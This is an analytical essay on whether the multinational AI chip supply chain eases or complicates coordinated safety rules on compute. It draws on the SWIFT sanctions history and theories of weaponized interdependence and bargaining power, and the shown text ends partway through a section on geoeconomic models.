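# Does a Distributed AI Supply Chain Make Coordinated Safety Governance Easier or Harder?

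## The AI supply chain and what safety governance needs from it

The AI supply chain is the series of industries that turns minerals, machines and chip designs into the data centres where companies train and run AI models. It spans many countries. A typical AI chip is designed in California. A factory in Taiwan uses Dutch machines to print the design onto silicon, often from Japan, and joins the result to memory from South Korea. Chris Miller, a professor at Tufts University, argued in a February 2026 lecture that no country today can make even a moderately advanced chip alone (described in Regan, *Chips and Chokepoints*, 2026).

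Many researchers and some governments want states to hold the most capable AI systems to common safety standards, meaning agreed requirements for how developers test, secure, build or release AI. Software is hard to regulate because anyone who has it can copy it. Proposals have therefore turned to compute, which means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models, and the number of operations this hardware performs. Compute governance is the usual name for rules that govern AI by tracking this hardware, limiting who gets it or attaching conditions to its use.

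AI hardware comes from several countries, so several governments can affect whether compute governance works. This may make coordination easier, because a state that makes something the others cannot do without can press them to accept common rules. But that state can also refuse to cooperate or demand concessions in return. The net effect depends on who controls each stage of the supply chain and how quickly others could replace them.

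### The chain from minerals to models

Chips begin as silicon wafers, thin polished discs that come mostly from five firms in Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea. Chipmakers and data-centre builders also need small amounts of less familiar materials, whose supply China dominates. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in power electronics and optical links. Gallium has no ore of its own, and refiners recover it as a by-product of processing aluminium ore, so geology does not explain China's share. Similarly, most cobalt comes from mines in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but China refines 79% of it.

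These minerals cost very little relative to the products that contain them, so a state that refines them gets almost no leverage from charging more and a good deal from being able to withhold them. Akimitsu uses a standard result from the theory of production, ∂ln C/∂ln p = θ, where C is the cost of making one unit of the product, p is the price of an input and θ is that input's share of the cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of a component's cost, doubling its price would raise the component's cost by a negligible tenth of a percent, but cutting off the supply would stop production.

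The next stage is chip design. The American company Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI accelerators, the processors that do most of the computation in training and running a model. Mulani (2025), in *An Evolving AI Supply Chain*, links Nvidia's position to CUDA, the software platform programmers use to write code for its chips, and notes that leading AI developers are investing more in their own custom chips. All these designers lay out their chips with specialised software from a handful of companies, most of them American.

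To turn a design into a chip, a factory projects the circuit pattern onto a wafer with light, etches it, deposits new material and repeats the cycle many times. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. American and Japanese firms lead in most other chipmaking tools.

Nvidia does not manufacture its own chips. It sends its designs to a foundry, a plant that makes chips for other companies, which in practice means the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC's share of foundry revenue reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) reported that the runners-up, Samsung of South Korea and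 SMIC of China, each had less than a twelfth of TSMC's share. These figures cover all contract chips, including the cheap ones in cars and appliances. Taiwan's lead is greater for the most advanced chips, but the 92% figure that still circulates, and that Akimitsu repeats, comes from 2021 sources and predates TSMC's production in Arizona.

An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Only three companies make it in quantity, and two of them, SK hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. SK hynix's share of HBM revenue fell from 64% in the second quarter of 2025 to 50% a year later, while Samsung's rose from 15% to 33%, according to Counterpoint Research figures that 박 reported in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (2026). Samsung may since have taken the lead. The investment firm Bernstein used South Korean export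 statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix, as 권 reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026).

Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one working unit. TSMC does about 90% of this too.

Cloud companies install the finished accelerators in data centres and rent them out. According to Synergy Research figures in Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026), businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and the American firms with at least 2% of the market together took 74% of it. Much of that money pays for ordinary computing, so market share is only a rough guide to who holds AI chips. Data centres also need electricity, and a new generator in the United States typically waits about five years for a grid connection. That bottleneck is severe but domestic,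 and no foreign government can use it as leverage.

Many companies build the models at the end of the chain, nearly all of them in China or the United States. Akimitsu counted 164 frontier models for 2025, of which Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones 68.

| Stage | Leading firms and home states | Concentration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical minerals | Chinese refiners | China: 99% of gallium, 93% of graphite processing, 90% of rare-earth processing | Akimitsu |
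| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco (Japan); GlobalWafers (Taiwan); Siltronic (Germany); SK Siltron (South Korea) | Top five: 90% | Akimitsu |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia (US) | About 86% | Akimitsu |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Siemens (Germany) | Top three: 74% | Akimitsu |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | Akimitsu |
| Chipmaking tools of all kinds | ASML (Netherlands); Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Top five: 70% | Akimitsu |
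| Fabrication (all contract chips) | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); SMIC (China) | 72.5%; 5.9%; 5.4% (Q2 2026) | Focus Taiwan; Evertiq |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | 50%; 33%; 18% (Q2 2026, rounded) | 박 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | Akimitsu |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (US); Alibaba (China) | 26%; 19%; 16%; 4% (Q3 2026) | Haranas |
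| Frontier models | Chinese and American developers | 48% and 41% of 2025 releases | Akimitsu |

Akimitsu compared concentration across the stages using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the percentage shares in a market. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal suppliers score 2,500. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Cloud scores 1,410, design software 2,030, advanced packaging 8,100 and gallium 9,804. Concentration broadly rises from the finished model back to the raw materials, but most public argument about monopoly in AI concerns the models.

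The index is much higher when calculated by country than by company. The frontier-model stage scored about 490 by developer in 2025, roughly what twenty equal companies would score, but has scored above 2,900 by country since 2023. For high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the shares in the table give about 3,900 by company and about 7,200 by country. The country score matters more for the politics of safety rules, since a single South Korean export rule would bind both SK hynix and Samsung, regardless of which was ahead.

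### Two meanings of "distributed"

People who call the AI supply chain distributed can mean either of two things, with opposite consequences for who holds power over it.

Suppose making an AI chip required only lithography, fabrication and memory. In one world, only the Netherlands can do the lithography, only Taiwan can do the fabrication, and only South Korea can make the memory. Any of the three can stop all AI chip production by refusing to do its part. In another world, all three countries can do all three jobs and have spare capacity. If one refuses, customers go to the other two, so no country can stop production alone. Both worlds have the same three chipmaking countries, so knowing where chips are made isn't enough to tell whether any one country can stop production.

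The first world is a co-production structure, a supply network in which several states each control a different necessary stage, so none can finish the product alone. Each state holds a necessary input, a good or service that the final product requires and that has no adequate substitute yet. In the second world, suppliers are duplicated, so no single state controls a necessary input. There is also an intermediate case. If only the Netherlands could do the lithography while many countries could do the rest, only the Netherlands would have a veto. This is a hub structure, a network in which one state, or a tight group of states, has authority over a stage that others cannot bypass.

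The definition of a hub refers to authority because a state can have power over a factory in another country. A government can restrict what foreign firms sell, usually because their goods contain or were made with its technology. Lawyers call this extraterritorial control, and the United States uses it for chips. Two governments may therefore have authority over a stage of the supply chain in Taiwan or the Netherlands.

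Market share is a poor guide to which stages are necessary. Miller said in the same lecture that China holds only a small part of the semiconductor supply chain, which is true by value. But China also refines nearly all the gallium, and a necessary input can make up a tiny share of the final price.

Spare capacity also matters. Miller calls it supply elasticity: dependence on a foreign supplier is less of a worry where there are many sources or where somebody can easily expand production. The American company Micron also makes HBM, but its 18% share could not soon replace South Korea's 83%. Counterpoint expects most of the big new memory plants to start production only in 2028, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the market. South Korea can therefore probably block the product for a couple of years, after which its position depends on what others have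 built. Duplication is already further along in ordinary memory chips, where the Chinese company CXMT had 9% of the market in the third quarter of 2026, alongside Samsung, SK hynix and Micron.

The real chain contains all three patterns. Taken as a whole, it is co-production, because the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, China and the United States each hold at least one stage that the others would struggle to replace. The United States is also close to being a hub, because it has the leading accelerator designer and much of the design software and toolmaking, and because its extraterritorial controls reach into other countries' stages. Ordinary memory, older types of chip and the models themselves have rival suppliers in rival states.

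Mulani expects the chain to become more "multi-polar" over the next decade as countries and companies pay for alternatives. This would spread power in one sense, but each successful alternative duplicates an existing part of the chain and so removes a veto that some state now holds.

### Four tests for a safety rule

A simple safety rule might require any developer that trains a model using more than a set amount of compute to let outside experts test it for dangerous abilities before release. Four conditions must hold for several states to apply this rule together and for it to make a difference.

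- The states that matter agree on the rule. These are the states where developers could train such a model, plus any whose refusal would leave a gap large enough to move the work into.
- They can find out who is complying, without having to take a government's or a company's word for it.
- Somebody can penalise a breach, at a cost that hurts the violator and that the punisher is willing to bear.
- The arrangement lasts through changes of government, new technology and the efforts of those who dislike it to escape.

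An arrangement that passes one test can still fail the next. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system, and then ran a large secret weapons programme for most of two decades. Agreement to the ban was nearly universal, but other states lacked the knowledge of who was complying, so the question of penalties hardly arose. Conversely, a state that controls a necessary stage of the supply chain might be able to punish anyone it likes but still find no one willing to help write the rule.

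### Why regulators look to hardware

The case for using hardware to meet these tests comes mainly from Sastry, Heim and colleagues' *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that four properties make compute a better point for governments to intervene than AI's other technical ingredients, data and algorithms.

Computing power is detectable because training a leading model often takes thousands of specialised chips in one large data centre, which uses a lot of electricity and is hard to hide. It is excludable because chips are physical objects that a seller can decline to deliver, whereas a trained model can cross a border as a file. It is quantifiable because officials can count chips, look up how many operations each performs per second, and estimate the upper limit on what a site could train. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with a few companies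 dominating several key steps, so a regulator tracking chips has only a few companies to deal with.

Sastry and colleagues argued that these properties could let governments see who is developing powerful AI, steer resources towards some uses and away from others, and enforce rules. Some of their mechanisms, such as requiring cloud companies to report very large training runs, need little more than a law, but they acknowledged that others still need basic research. The co-authors also disagreed about which mechanisms would be desirable at all.

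The properties help most with two of the four tests, knowledge and penalties. Detectability and quantifiability help with knowledge, although the paper's phrase "easily measured, reported, and verified" is optimistic about verification, because counting the chips in a building is much easier than establishing what they computed last month. Excludability makes it possible to penalize violators by no longer selling them chips. Concentration makes this penalty practical, since a ban is far easier to police across a handful of suppliers than across hundreds.

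They do much less for durability. Sastry and colleagues listed ways that control through compute could weaken: buyers smuggle chips or build a separate supply chain, better algorithms let developers do more with less hardware, and some dangerous specialised models never needed much compute. They advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone to protect privacy, which is sensible but means that compute rules will miss those small models.

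None of the properties covers agreement, and the fourth leaves out a difficulty because it concerns how few actors dominate the key steps, but not which governments those actors answer to. Three monopolies are equally concentrated in this sense whether they are in one country or three. If they are all in one country, its government can threaten to cut off a violator on its own authority, for safety or any other reason. If they are in three countries, any of the three governments can still make the threat, but each has to consider what the other two could withhold in return.

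## How control of a hub becomes power: the theory and the SWIFT case

The best-documented hub is SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, a Belgian cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions. Nearly every large bank belongs to it. Since 2001 the United States has used SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money, and the United States and Europe have pressured it into cutting off Iranian and Russian banks. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) based their general theory of "weaponized interdependence" largely on this case. They argued that globalization has created hubs in several economic networks, and that a state with authority over a hub can watch or coerce other states that depend on it.

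### The hopeful view

Farrell and Newman were arguing against a more optimistic tradition. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose work in the 1970s made interdependence a central topic in international relations, knew that a country is open to pressure when it relies on another for something it cannot replace. But they stressed that dependence usually runs both ways, so a state that cuts a tie also hurts itself. They accepted that the United States initially looked like a hub, but expected other hubs to appear and other countries to form more links with each other, which would shrink the imbalance over time. Nye later applied similar reasoning to cyberattacks, arguing that states with entangled systems have a reason not to damage them.

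Anne-Marie Slaughter, a scholar of international law, took the idea further. She compared world politics to a web with so many paths between any two points that success depends on finding the right partners. She called this "power with" others, in contrast to "power over" them.

If this tradition is right, a supply chain spread over many countries should itself push states to cooperate. Farrell and Newman accept that the networks exist but think they become more lopsided as they grow.

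### Why networks grow hubs

A network consists of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. A node's degree is the number of ties it has. Farrell and Newman drew on research showing that in large networks, a few nodes usually end up with a very high degree and most with a low one.

One cause is preferential attachment, the tendency of newcomers to connect to nodes that already have many connections. In the simplest mathematical model, the probability that a newcomer connects to node i is kᵢ / Σⱼkⱼ, where kᵢ is the number of connections node i already has and the sum runs over all existing nodes. A bank with 40 connections is 40 times as likely to get the next one as a bank with a single connection. After thousands of newcomers have joined, small early differences grow very large.

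Network effects also favour a central hub. A messaging service becomes more useful to each bank as more banks join, and a central service is cheap to run. SWIFT now has about 11,500 members. Connecting every pair directly would take about 66 million lines, while connecting each member to the centre takes only about 11,500.

The third mechanism is lock-in. Once nearly all banks use one service, a bank that switches alone has nobody to write to, so even a better rival has to persuade many banks to move at about the same time.

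Companies build hubs to save money or to dominate a market, and governments find out later what they can do with them, without having to plan any of it. Farrell and Newman also limit the claim, because users will leave a hub once staying is worse for them than leaving, and some markets never develop one. Oil, for example, has too many buyers and sellers for anyone to control it from a single point.

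This account of how hubs form fits payment messages better than chipmaking. A chip supplier may have few customers, and so a low degree in the network, yet be impossible to bypass because nobody else has the skill to make its product. Losing some customers would weaken SWIFT's position but not the supplier's, which could instead collapse if one competitor caught up. The second half of the theory, on what governments can do with a hub, applies more easily to both cases.

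### Watching and excluding

Farrell and Newman distinguished two kinds of power over a hub. The panopticon effect is the power to gather information from what passes through it. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could see into every cell. The chokepoint effect is the power to deny others access to the hub.

Neither is new. Before the First World War, London was the centre of world trade finance and insurance, so British planners could see where strategic goods were going and how to interrupt them. Britain also had a near monopoly on the communications that trade relied on, and planned to use it against its enemies' economies. Germany responded by developing wireless to avoid relying on British undersea cables.

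A state that controls a hub can obstruct a target's dealings with others. With the more familiar forms of economic power, a country closes its large market to foreigners or refuses to sell something scarce, and the target can look for other partners. Without SWIFT, the United States and the EU could have shut Iran out of their own banking systems, but Iran could have moved its business to banks elsewhere much more easily.

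Of the four tests for a safety rule, watching helps with knowledge and excluding with penalties, but neither produces agreement.

### Two conditions, and the internet as a contrast

Farrell and Newman argue that a hub on a country's territory gives its government this power only if the state meets two conditions. The state needs jurisdiction over the hub, meaning legal or physical authority over the organisation that runs it. It also needs domestic institutions able to act, such as an agency with the staff and legal powers to demand data or order an exclusion.

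The United States has such an agency for finance, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which runs US sanctions. The EU has large banks and jurisdiction over SWIFT, but it has no equivalent office, and its sanctions require the unanimous agreement of its member states. Farrell and Newman therefore expected that the United States and the EU could use SWIFT both to watch others and to exclude them, as long as the two agreed.

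Farrell and Newman used the internet to test the second condition. Internet traffic can in principle take many routes, and in the 1990s Bill Clinton, among others, thought no government could control it. But the network became concentrated too. About 300 undersea cables carried 97% of the traffic between continents, and when a ship's anchor cut two of them near Egypt in 2008, much of the Middle East and South Asia lost its connection. A few American companies came to hold much of the world's data. Farrell and Newman also cited an estimate that 70% of web traffic passed through Northern Virginia, though this figure is hard to check.

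The United States had jurisdiction over most of these hubs and did not need its allies' permission to use them. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, obtained data from technology companies through a programme called PRISM and copied traffic in bulk from cables and exchange points. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, called this "a home game for us".

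The United States could watch the internet on its own, but it rarely tried to use it as a chokepoint by cutting anyone off. American law had largely left online companies to regulate themselves, so officials had few ways to make them exclude a customer. Successive administrations also believed that an open internet spread democracy and helped American business. They even wrote exceptions into the sanctions on Iran so that technology companies could keep serving people there.

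The restraint had limits. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on an export blacklist, and Google had to stop supplying its apps for new Huawei phones. The government used export law to do what it could not do under internet law. A state's institutions can therefore change faster than the network does, so a government that cannot use its position today may be able to in a few years.

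### How banks built SWIFT

In the early 1970s, banks sent international payment orders by telegram or telex, which was slow and insecure. First National City Bank of New York, now Citibank, developed a replacement called MARTI and hoped to sell it to other banks. Its competitors did not want to depend on a rival's system. In 1973 a group of 239 banks from 15 countries founded SWIFT as a jointly owned alternative, and it carried its first message in 1977. The founders put the headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London.

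The banks created SWIFT because they feared a hub controlled by someone else. They set it up so that no single bank or financial centre would control it, but basing it in Belgium also placed it under what is now EU law.

The table combines figures from two pages on Swift's website, *Our story* and *Who we are*, with Farrell and Newman's figures for 2016.

| Date | Institutions | Countries | Messages | Source |
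|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 239 | 15 | None yet | Swift |
| 1977 | 518 | 22 | Service begins | Swift |
| End of the 1980s | Over 2,800 | Not given | Nearly 300 million a year | Swift |
| End of the 2000s | 9,000 | 200, with territories | 3.76 billion a year | Swift |
| 2016 | About 11,000 | Over 200 | Over 6.5 billion a year | Farrell and Newman |
| Latest | Over 11,500 | Over 220, with territories | Over 53 million a day | Swift |

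Regulators contributed to this growth. In the 1990s SWIFT refused to admit La Poste, the French postal service, because it was not a traditional bank. The European Commission concluded in 1997 that SWIFT had a monopoly on international payment messages and pressed it to open its membership. This was ordinary competition policy, but the change brought in more institutions and made everyone more dependent on the hub.

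SWIFT carries payment instructions, while the money moves through accounts that banks hold with one another. For dollar payments, most of the important accounts are at American banks. A bank that loses access to SWIFT can still send orders by email or encrypted telegram, although this is slow and cumbersome. But a bank can hardly make dollar payments at all if no American bank will deal with it. So the EU has the more direct authority over the messages and the United States over the dollars, and SWIFT's large member banks need access to both.

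### From refusing requests to answering subpoenas

Governments noticed the value of SWIFT's records well before 2001. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, asked for access. SWIFT refused, and continued to refuse access for the rest of the decade, arguing that it was a carrier, like a telephone company, and that investigators should go to the banks that had made the payments. Its former chief executive Lenny Schrank later recalled that the 1992 request was when the organisation first began "to think the unthinkable", that authorities might want its data.

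After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury decided it could legally subpoena SWIFT's records. SWIFT kept a full copy of its data in Virginia, which made it very difficult to refuse. The Treasury used the data to map terrorist networks through their payments, and the programme stayed secret until *The New York Times* reported it in 2006.

Many Europeans objected on privacy grounds. SWIFT opened a data centre in Switzerland and stopped copying messages between European banks to Virginia, so the United States needed Europe's consent to obtain them. The Obama administration sent Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner to lobby for it. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010 and approved a revised one that summer. Under the revised agreement, the EU's police agency, Europol, checks each American request. European governments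 were mostly content with the arrangement because the Americans shared what they found.

SWIFT still described itself as neutral in October 2012, after it had been answering American subpoenas for about a decade and had expelled much of Iran's banking system that March. *Neutrality and Governance in a Weaponized World* (Heath, 2024) quotes SWIFT's chief executive, Gottfried Leibbrandt, as saying that October that "we connect everybody and we do not listen in on the conversation".

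### Iran in 2012 and 2018

The campaign to expel Iran's banks began with a private group, United Against Nuclear Iran, whose leaders included former American diplomats. In January 2012 it wrote to SWIFT, accusing Iran of using the network to pay for its nuclear programme. SWIFT had 19 Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions among its users, according to its annual report for 2010. On 2 February the US Senate Banking Committee approved language that would have let the government impose sanctions on SWIFT. In March the EU, which had its own worries about the nuclear programme, banned messaging services to the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them. Lázaro Campos, then SWIFT's chief executive, called this "an extraordinary and unprecedented step".

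Iran's central bank and most of its large commercial banks could no longer use the main channel for international payments. Iran made reconnection to SWIFT a priority in its nuclear negotiations with the United States, the other permanent members of the UN Security Council and Germany. The July 2015 agreement limited Iran's nuclear programme and lifted sanctions, including the SWIFT ban.

This is the strongest evidence that a cut-off can change a government's behaviour, but it does not isolate the effect of SWIFT. The EU also stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012, and the United States was threatening foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank. Any of these measures could have led Iran to negotiate. Iran's leaders insisted on regaining access to SWIFT, which shows at least that they thought losing it had harmed the country.

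In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the agreement and announced that the sanctions would return. European governments wanted to keep the deal, and the EU updated a law that forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. SWIFT now faced conflicting demands from American and European authorities. In November it suspended the Iranian banks, saying that it was protecting the stability of the financial system, not that it was complying with American demands.

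In January 2019, France, Germany and Britain created a company called INSTEX (Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges) to try to keep some trade with Iran going. Several other European states later joined. INSTEX was meant to avoid sending money across the Iranian border. If a German company sold medicine to Iran and a French company bought pistachios from there, the French buyer would pay the German seller inside Europe. A matching institution in Iran would arrange for the Iranian importer to pay the Iranian exporter.

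INSTEX completed its only transaction, an export of medical goods, in March 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023. They blamed Iran for obstructing it, but companies with business in the United States also had little to gain from using a channel that Washington disliked. Olini (2026), in *La weaponizzazione di SWIFT*, argues that the main obstacle to European financial autonomy is that actors between the two sides are unwilling to accept the consequences of falling out with Washington. INSTEX supports this argument, since European governments designed an alternative but could not get companies to use it.

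### Russia since 2022

Russia had plenty of warning. Western politicians discussed removing it from SWIFT after it annexed Crimea in 2014, and Dmitry Medvedev, then prime minister, threatened a response "without limits". The Russian central bank started work on its own messaging system that year.

Some Russian banks were cut off from SWIFT after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Becker Friedman Institute describes the measures of 26 and 27 February, which included the ban, as a coordinated response. In March, the EU named seven banks to be excluded. It left out Sberbank, the largest Russian bank, and Gazprombank because European buyers still paid for Russian oil and gas through them. The EU added Sberbank to the ban in June.

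Since then the EU has extended the ban in stages. Its 21st sanctions package, in 2026, cut off another 33 banks, according to Finance.ua's Ukrainian news report *ЄС відключив 33 російські банки від SWIFT у межах нового пакета санкцій*. Measures from the same year reached nearly all major Russian banks, according to *The EU extends sanctions to nearly all major Russian banks* by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). On 23 November 2026 the Commission proposed a 22nd package that would remove about 60 more, according to Anadolu Agency's *European Commission presents latest sanctions package against Russia* (2026). It would also target cryptocurrency and payment networks, and third countries that help Russia evade the sanctions. The Commission has also launched a task force on cryptocurrency, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils new sweeping sanctions against Russia targeting banks, energy,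 sports* (2026).

The EU used the chokepoint selectively, and after more than four years it was still finding dozens of banks to remove. Banks outside the ban remained available as channels, and the EU chose to leave some open because closing them would have hurt its own energy supply. This staged approach spared Europe some immediate pain but gave Russian companies time to arrange substitutes.

The direct effects are again hard to separate from those of other measures. Western governments froze much of the Russian central bank's foreign reserves at about the same time. The rouble fell sharply, then recovered within weeks as Russia restricted capital movements and kept earning money from energy. Noor (2026), in *Weaponized Interdependence and Collective Resilience*, concludes that losing SWIFT hurt Russia's payments and currency but did not deter its aggression. That is a fair reading, although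 nobody can observe how Russia would have fought with its banks fully connected.

### The Russian and Chinese alternatives

Russia's central bank launched its messaging system, SPFS, in 2017. IESE Insight reports high take-up inside Russia and says some banks have joined from countries in its area of influence. SPFS protects domestic payments well because Russia can require its own banks to use it. Foreign banks have less reason to join because the network is small, and sanctions have made it harder to expand. In 2024 the EU banned European banks operating outside Russia from connecting to it. Russia publishes little about SPFS's foreign traffic.

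China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) is much more important. China began building it in 2012, just after SWIFT expelled the Iranian banks, and opened it in 2015. Unlike SWIFT, it settles payments in yuan as well as carrying messages. At the end of August 2026 it had 1,853 participants, 211 of them directly connected, and about 5,300 banks in 192 countries and regions made payments through it, according to People's Daily Online's *الصين توسع شبكة المدفوعات عبر الحدود بشكل متزايد* (2026). It handled 182.8 trillion yuan, about $27.4 trillion, in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Bloomberg calculated the figure, which 凤凰网's *CIPS前10个月交易182.8万亿元创新高，人民币国际化转向投资驱动* (2026) reports.

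This is a large sum but small next to SWIFT's traffic. SWIFT says the equivalent of the world's annual GDP passes over its network roughly every three days. World GDP is roughly $120 trillion, so SWIFT carries instructions worth more in one day than CIPS processed in ten months. This comparison overstates the gap, since SWIFT also carries securities transactions and several messages can concern one payment, but no reasonable correction would close it.

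CIPS matters more for payments in yuan. SWIFT ranked the yuan fifth among currencies in August 2026, with 3.26% of global payments by value (EconoTimes, *PBOC Governor Says Yuan Ranks Third Under Broader Payment Measure*, 2026). Pan Gongsheng, the governor of China's central bank, puts its share at 6% to 7% once CIPS and banks' internal transfers are included (Ding, *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says*, 2026). Pan has an interest in a high number, but the Peterson Institute, an American think tank, inferred that more yuan payments were bypassing SWIFT, because the yuan's share of SWIFT payments had fallen from a peak of 4.7% in July 2024 while CIPS volumes kept setting records (cited in 凤凰网).

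Fear of sanctions is only one reason for this growth. Goldman Sachs found that bond investment accounts for 46% of cross-border yuan transactions, the largest use. The yuan's share in settling China's goods trade has also risen, from 13% in 2019 to 30%. Much of this would probably have happened anyway as China's economy grew and its financial markets opened.

The panopticon effect may weaken faster than the chokepoint effect. A country can escape the panopticon by moving only the payments it wants to hide, but to escape the chokepoint it needs a substitute for most of its foreign payments, including those in dollars and euros, and CIPS does not provide one. SWIFT could therefore remain the dominant network for decades while becoming much less useful for spotting the transactions that governments care about most. As more banks use CIPS, China can see more payments and threaten to cut off more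 of them.

### What the critics add

The most substantial early test of the theory was *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2021 collection of essays by specialists in finance, energy, telecommunications and other fields. In the introduction, Drezner accepted that the phenomenon is real but warned that people had started to see it everywhere. Russia had tried to use its gas pipelines to extract concessions from its neighbours, with uneven results. Fears that China would exploit its position in medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic turned out to be exaggerated.

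Drezner's explanation for the weak results in energy and transport was that states built many of those networks, which made potential users wary of joining. Users worried less about SWIFT and the internet, which private companies and non-profit organisations built. The longer a government leaves a hub alone, the safer it seems and the more users it attracts. Powerful hubs therefore tend to develop while nobody expects them to be used as weapons. This makes it harder to build a new hub for enforcing AI rules, since every state invited to join would know its purpose. An existing hub that companies created for their own reasons would be easier to use, at least the first time.

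Drezner also distinguished how often states use coercion from how often it works. A state with a hub can apply pressure easily and without many allies, so it will do so more often. But targets still decide whether to give in for much the same reasons as with older sanctions. They are more likely to concede when the demands are clear, several countries support the pressure, no outside power rescues them, and they do not expect a long conflict in which conceding now would weaken them later. Trump's financial sanctions on Iran and Venezuela had won no concessions by 2021, although the threat of penalties had made America's European allies comply. Drezner allowed that a hub might still make coercion more effective in one way, because better information may help a state aim its pressure more precisely.

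This qualifies Farrell and Newman's theory without contradicting it. The SWIFT case supports their account of which states have the means to coerce others through networks, but they said less about when a target gives in.

Heath (2025), in *Constructing a global panopticon*, makes a different criticism, arguing from the history of SWIFT that legal interventions at critical points made its weaponization possible. Heath identifies four legal processes: herding, enclosure, legibility and jurisdictional politics. The European Commission's intervention in 1997 looks like herding, because it opened SWIFT to more institutions and so drew them into the hub. The long argument over the data centre in Virginia was clearly jurisdictional politics. In Farrell and Newman's account, market forces mostly create the hub, and the law matters mainly when a state comes to use it. In Heath's account, governments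 are more responsible for the hub's existence. They also have more control over the next one, because rules on competition, data storage and record-keeping help determine who can monitor what.

### One government to close, two to reopen

Farrell and Newman expected the United States and the EU to get their way through SWIFT when they agreed, and thought Washington might struggle against united European opposition. Drezner wrote that control of a hub makes multilateral cooperation unnecessary. The events of 2018 support Drezner on the narrow question of whether SWIFT would act. The EU had jurisdiction, a law against complying with the American sanctions and a strong wish to keep Iran connected, but SWIFT still yielded to the American threat.

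The two exclusions of Iran from SWIFT support Farrell and Newman on whether exclusion achieved its purpose. In 2012 the United States and the European Union excluded Iran together, and three years later they had a negotiated limit on its nuclear programme. In 2018 the United States acted alone, and by the time Drezner wrote, Iran had made no concessions and America's closest allies had spent two years trying to build a way round its sanctions. Newman drew the same contrast in an interview for The Wilson Quarterly's *Panopticons and Chokepoints* (2020), saying that Washington was using the same tools as before but without consulting its allies, who "might just not be there" when it needed them later.

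Two episodes can't prove that agreement made the difference. The American demands in 2018 went far beyond the nuclear programme, which on Drezner's account would have made them harder to meet in any case. Agreement is also not enough, because the United States and Europe acted together on the Russian cut-offs in 2022 and the war went on.

Still, agreement between the United States and the EU probably mattered in the Iranian case. Sanctions work as a bargaining tool only if the target believes they will end when it complies. Either power could get Iran's banks cut off from SWIFT, the EU by ordering the cooperative to expel them and the United States by threatening it, but reconnecting them required both. In 2015 the two could together offer Iran valuable relief in return for limits on its nuclear programme. After 2018 the Europeans could offer very little, since they could neither make SWIFT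 take the banks back nor persuade their own companies to trade with Iran. The United States could still offer relief, but it had just withdrawn the relief it granted in 2015, so Iran had strong reason to doubt that a second offer would last any longer.

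## How supply structure divides bargaining power

Bargaining power comes from being able to withhold something from a party whose outside option is poor. A party's outside option is what it can still obtain if bargaining fails. For example, how much Iran would concede for access to SWIFT depended on how well it could manage without SWIFT.

Suppose a chipmaker earns 100 a year using a foreign machine and could earn 70 with the next best one. It will give up at most 30 a year to keep the foreign machine, whether the seller's government wants money, a ban on certain customers or safety inspections. If no other machine can do the job, it will give up as much as 100. If the seller would lose 20 a year without the sale, the chipmaker has some bargaining power too, and may doubt that the seller would refuse to sell.

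### One dominant state

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, a paper in the journal Econometrica, built a model of the world economy on this reasoning. It starts from trade that courts cannot fully police. A firm orders inputs, receives them and then decides whether to pay. If it cheats a supplier, that supplier never deals with it again. The firm stays honest as long as

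gain from cheating ≤ δ × (future value with all suppliers − future value without this one),

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the firm cares about the future.

A dominant state, or hegemon, can make suppliers in several industries act together, so that anyone who cheats one supplier loses access to all of them. Clayton and colleagues call this a joint threat. One of their examples is China's Belt and Road Initiative, which combines loans with infrastructure and manufactured goods. A government that defaults on an ordinary foreign loan may lose only future loans. If it would also lose Chinese machinery, it has less reason to default, so China can lend it more. The borrower gains from the larger loan and will accept some political conditions to get it.

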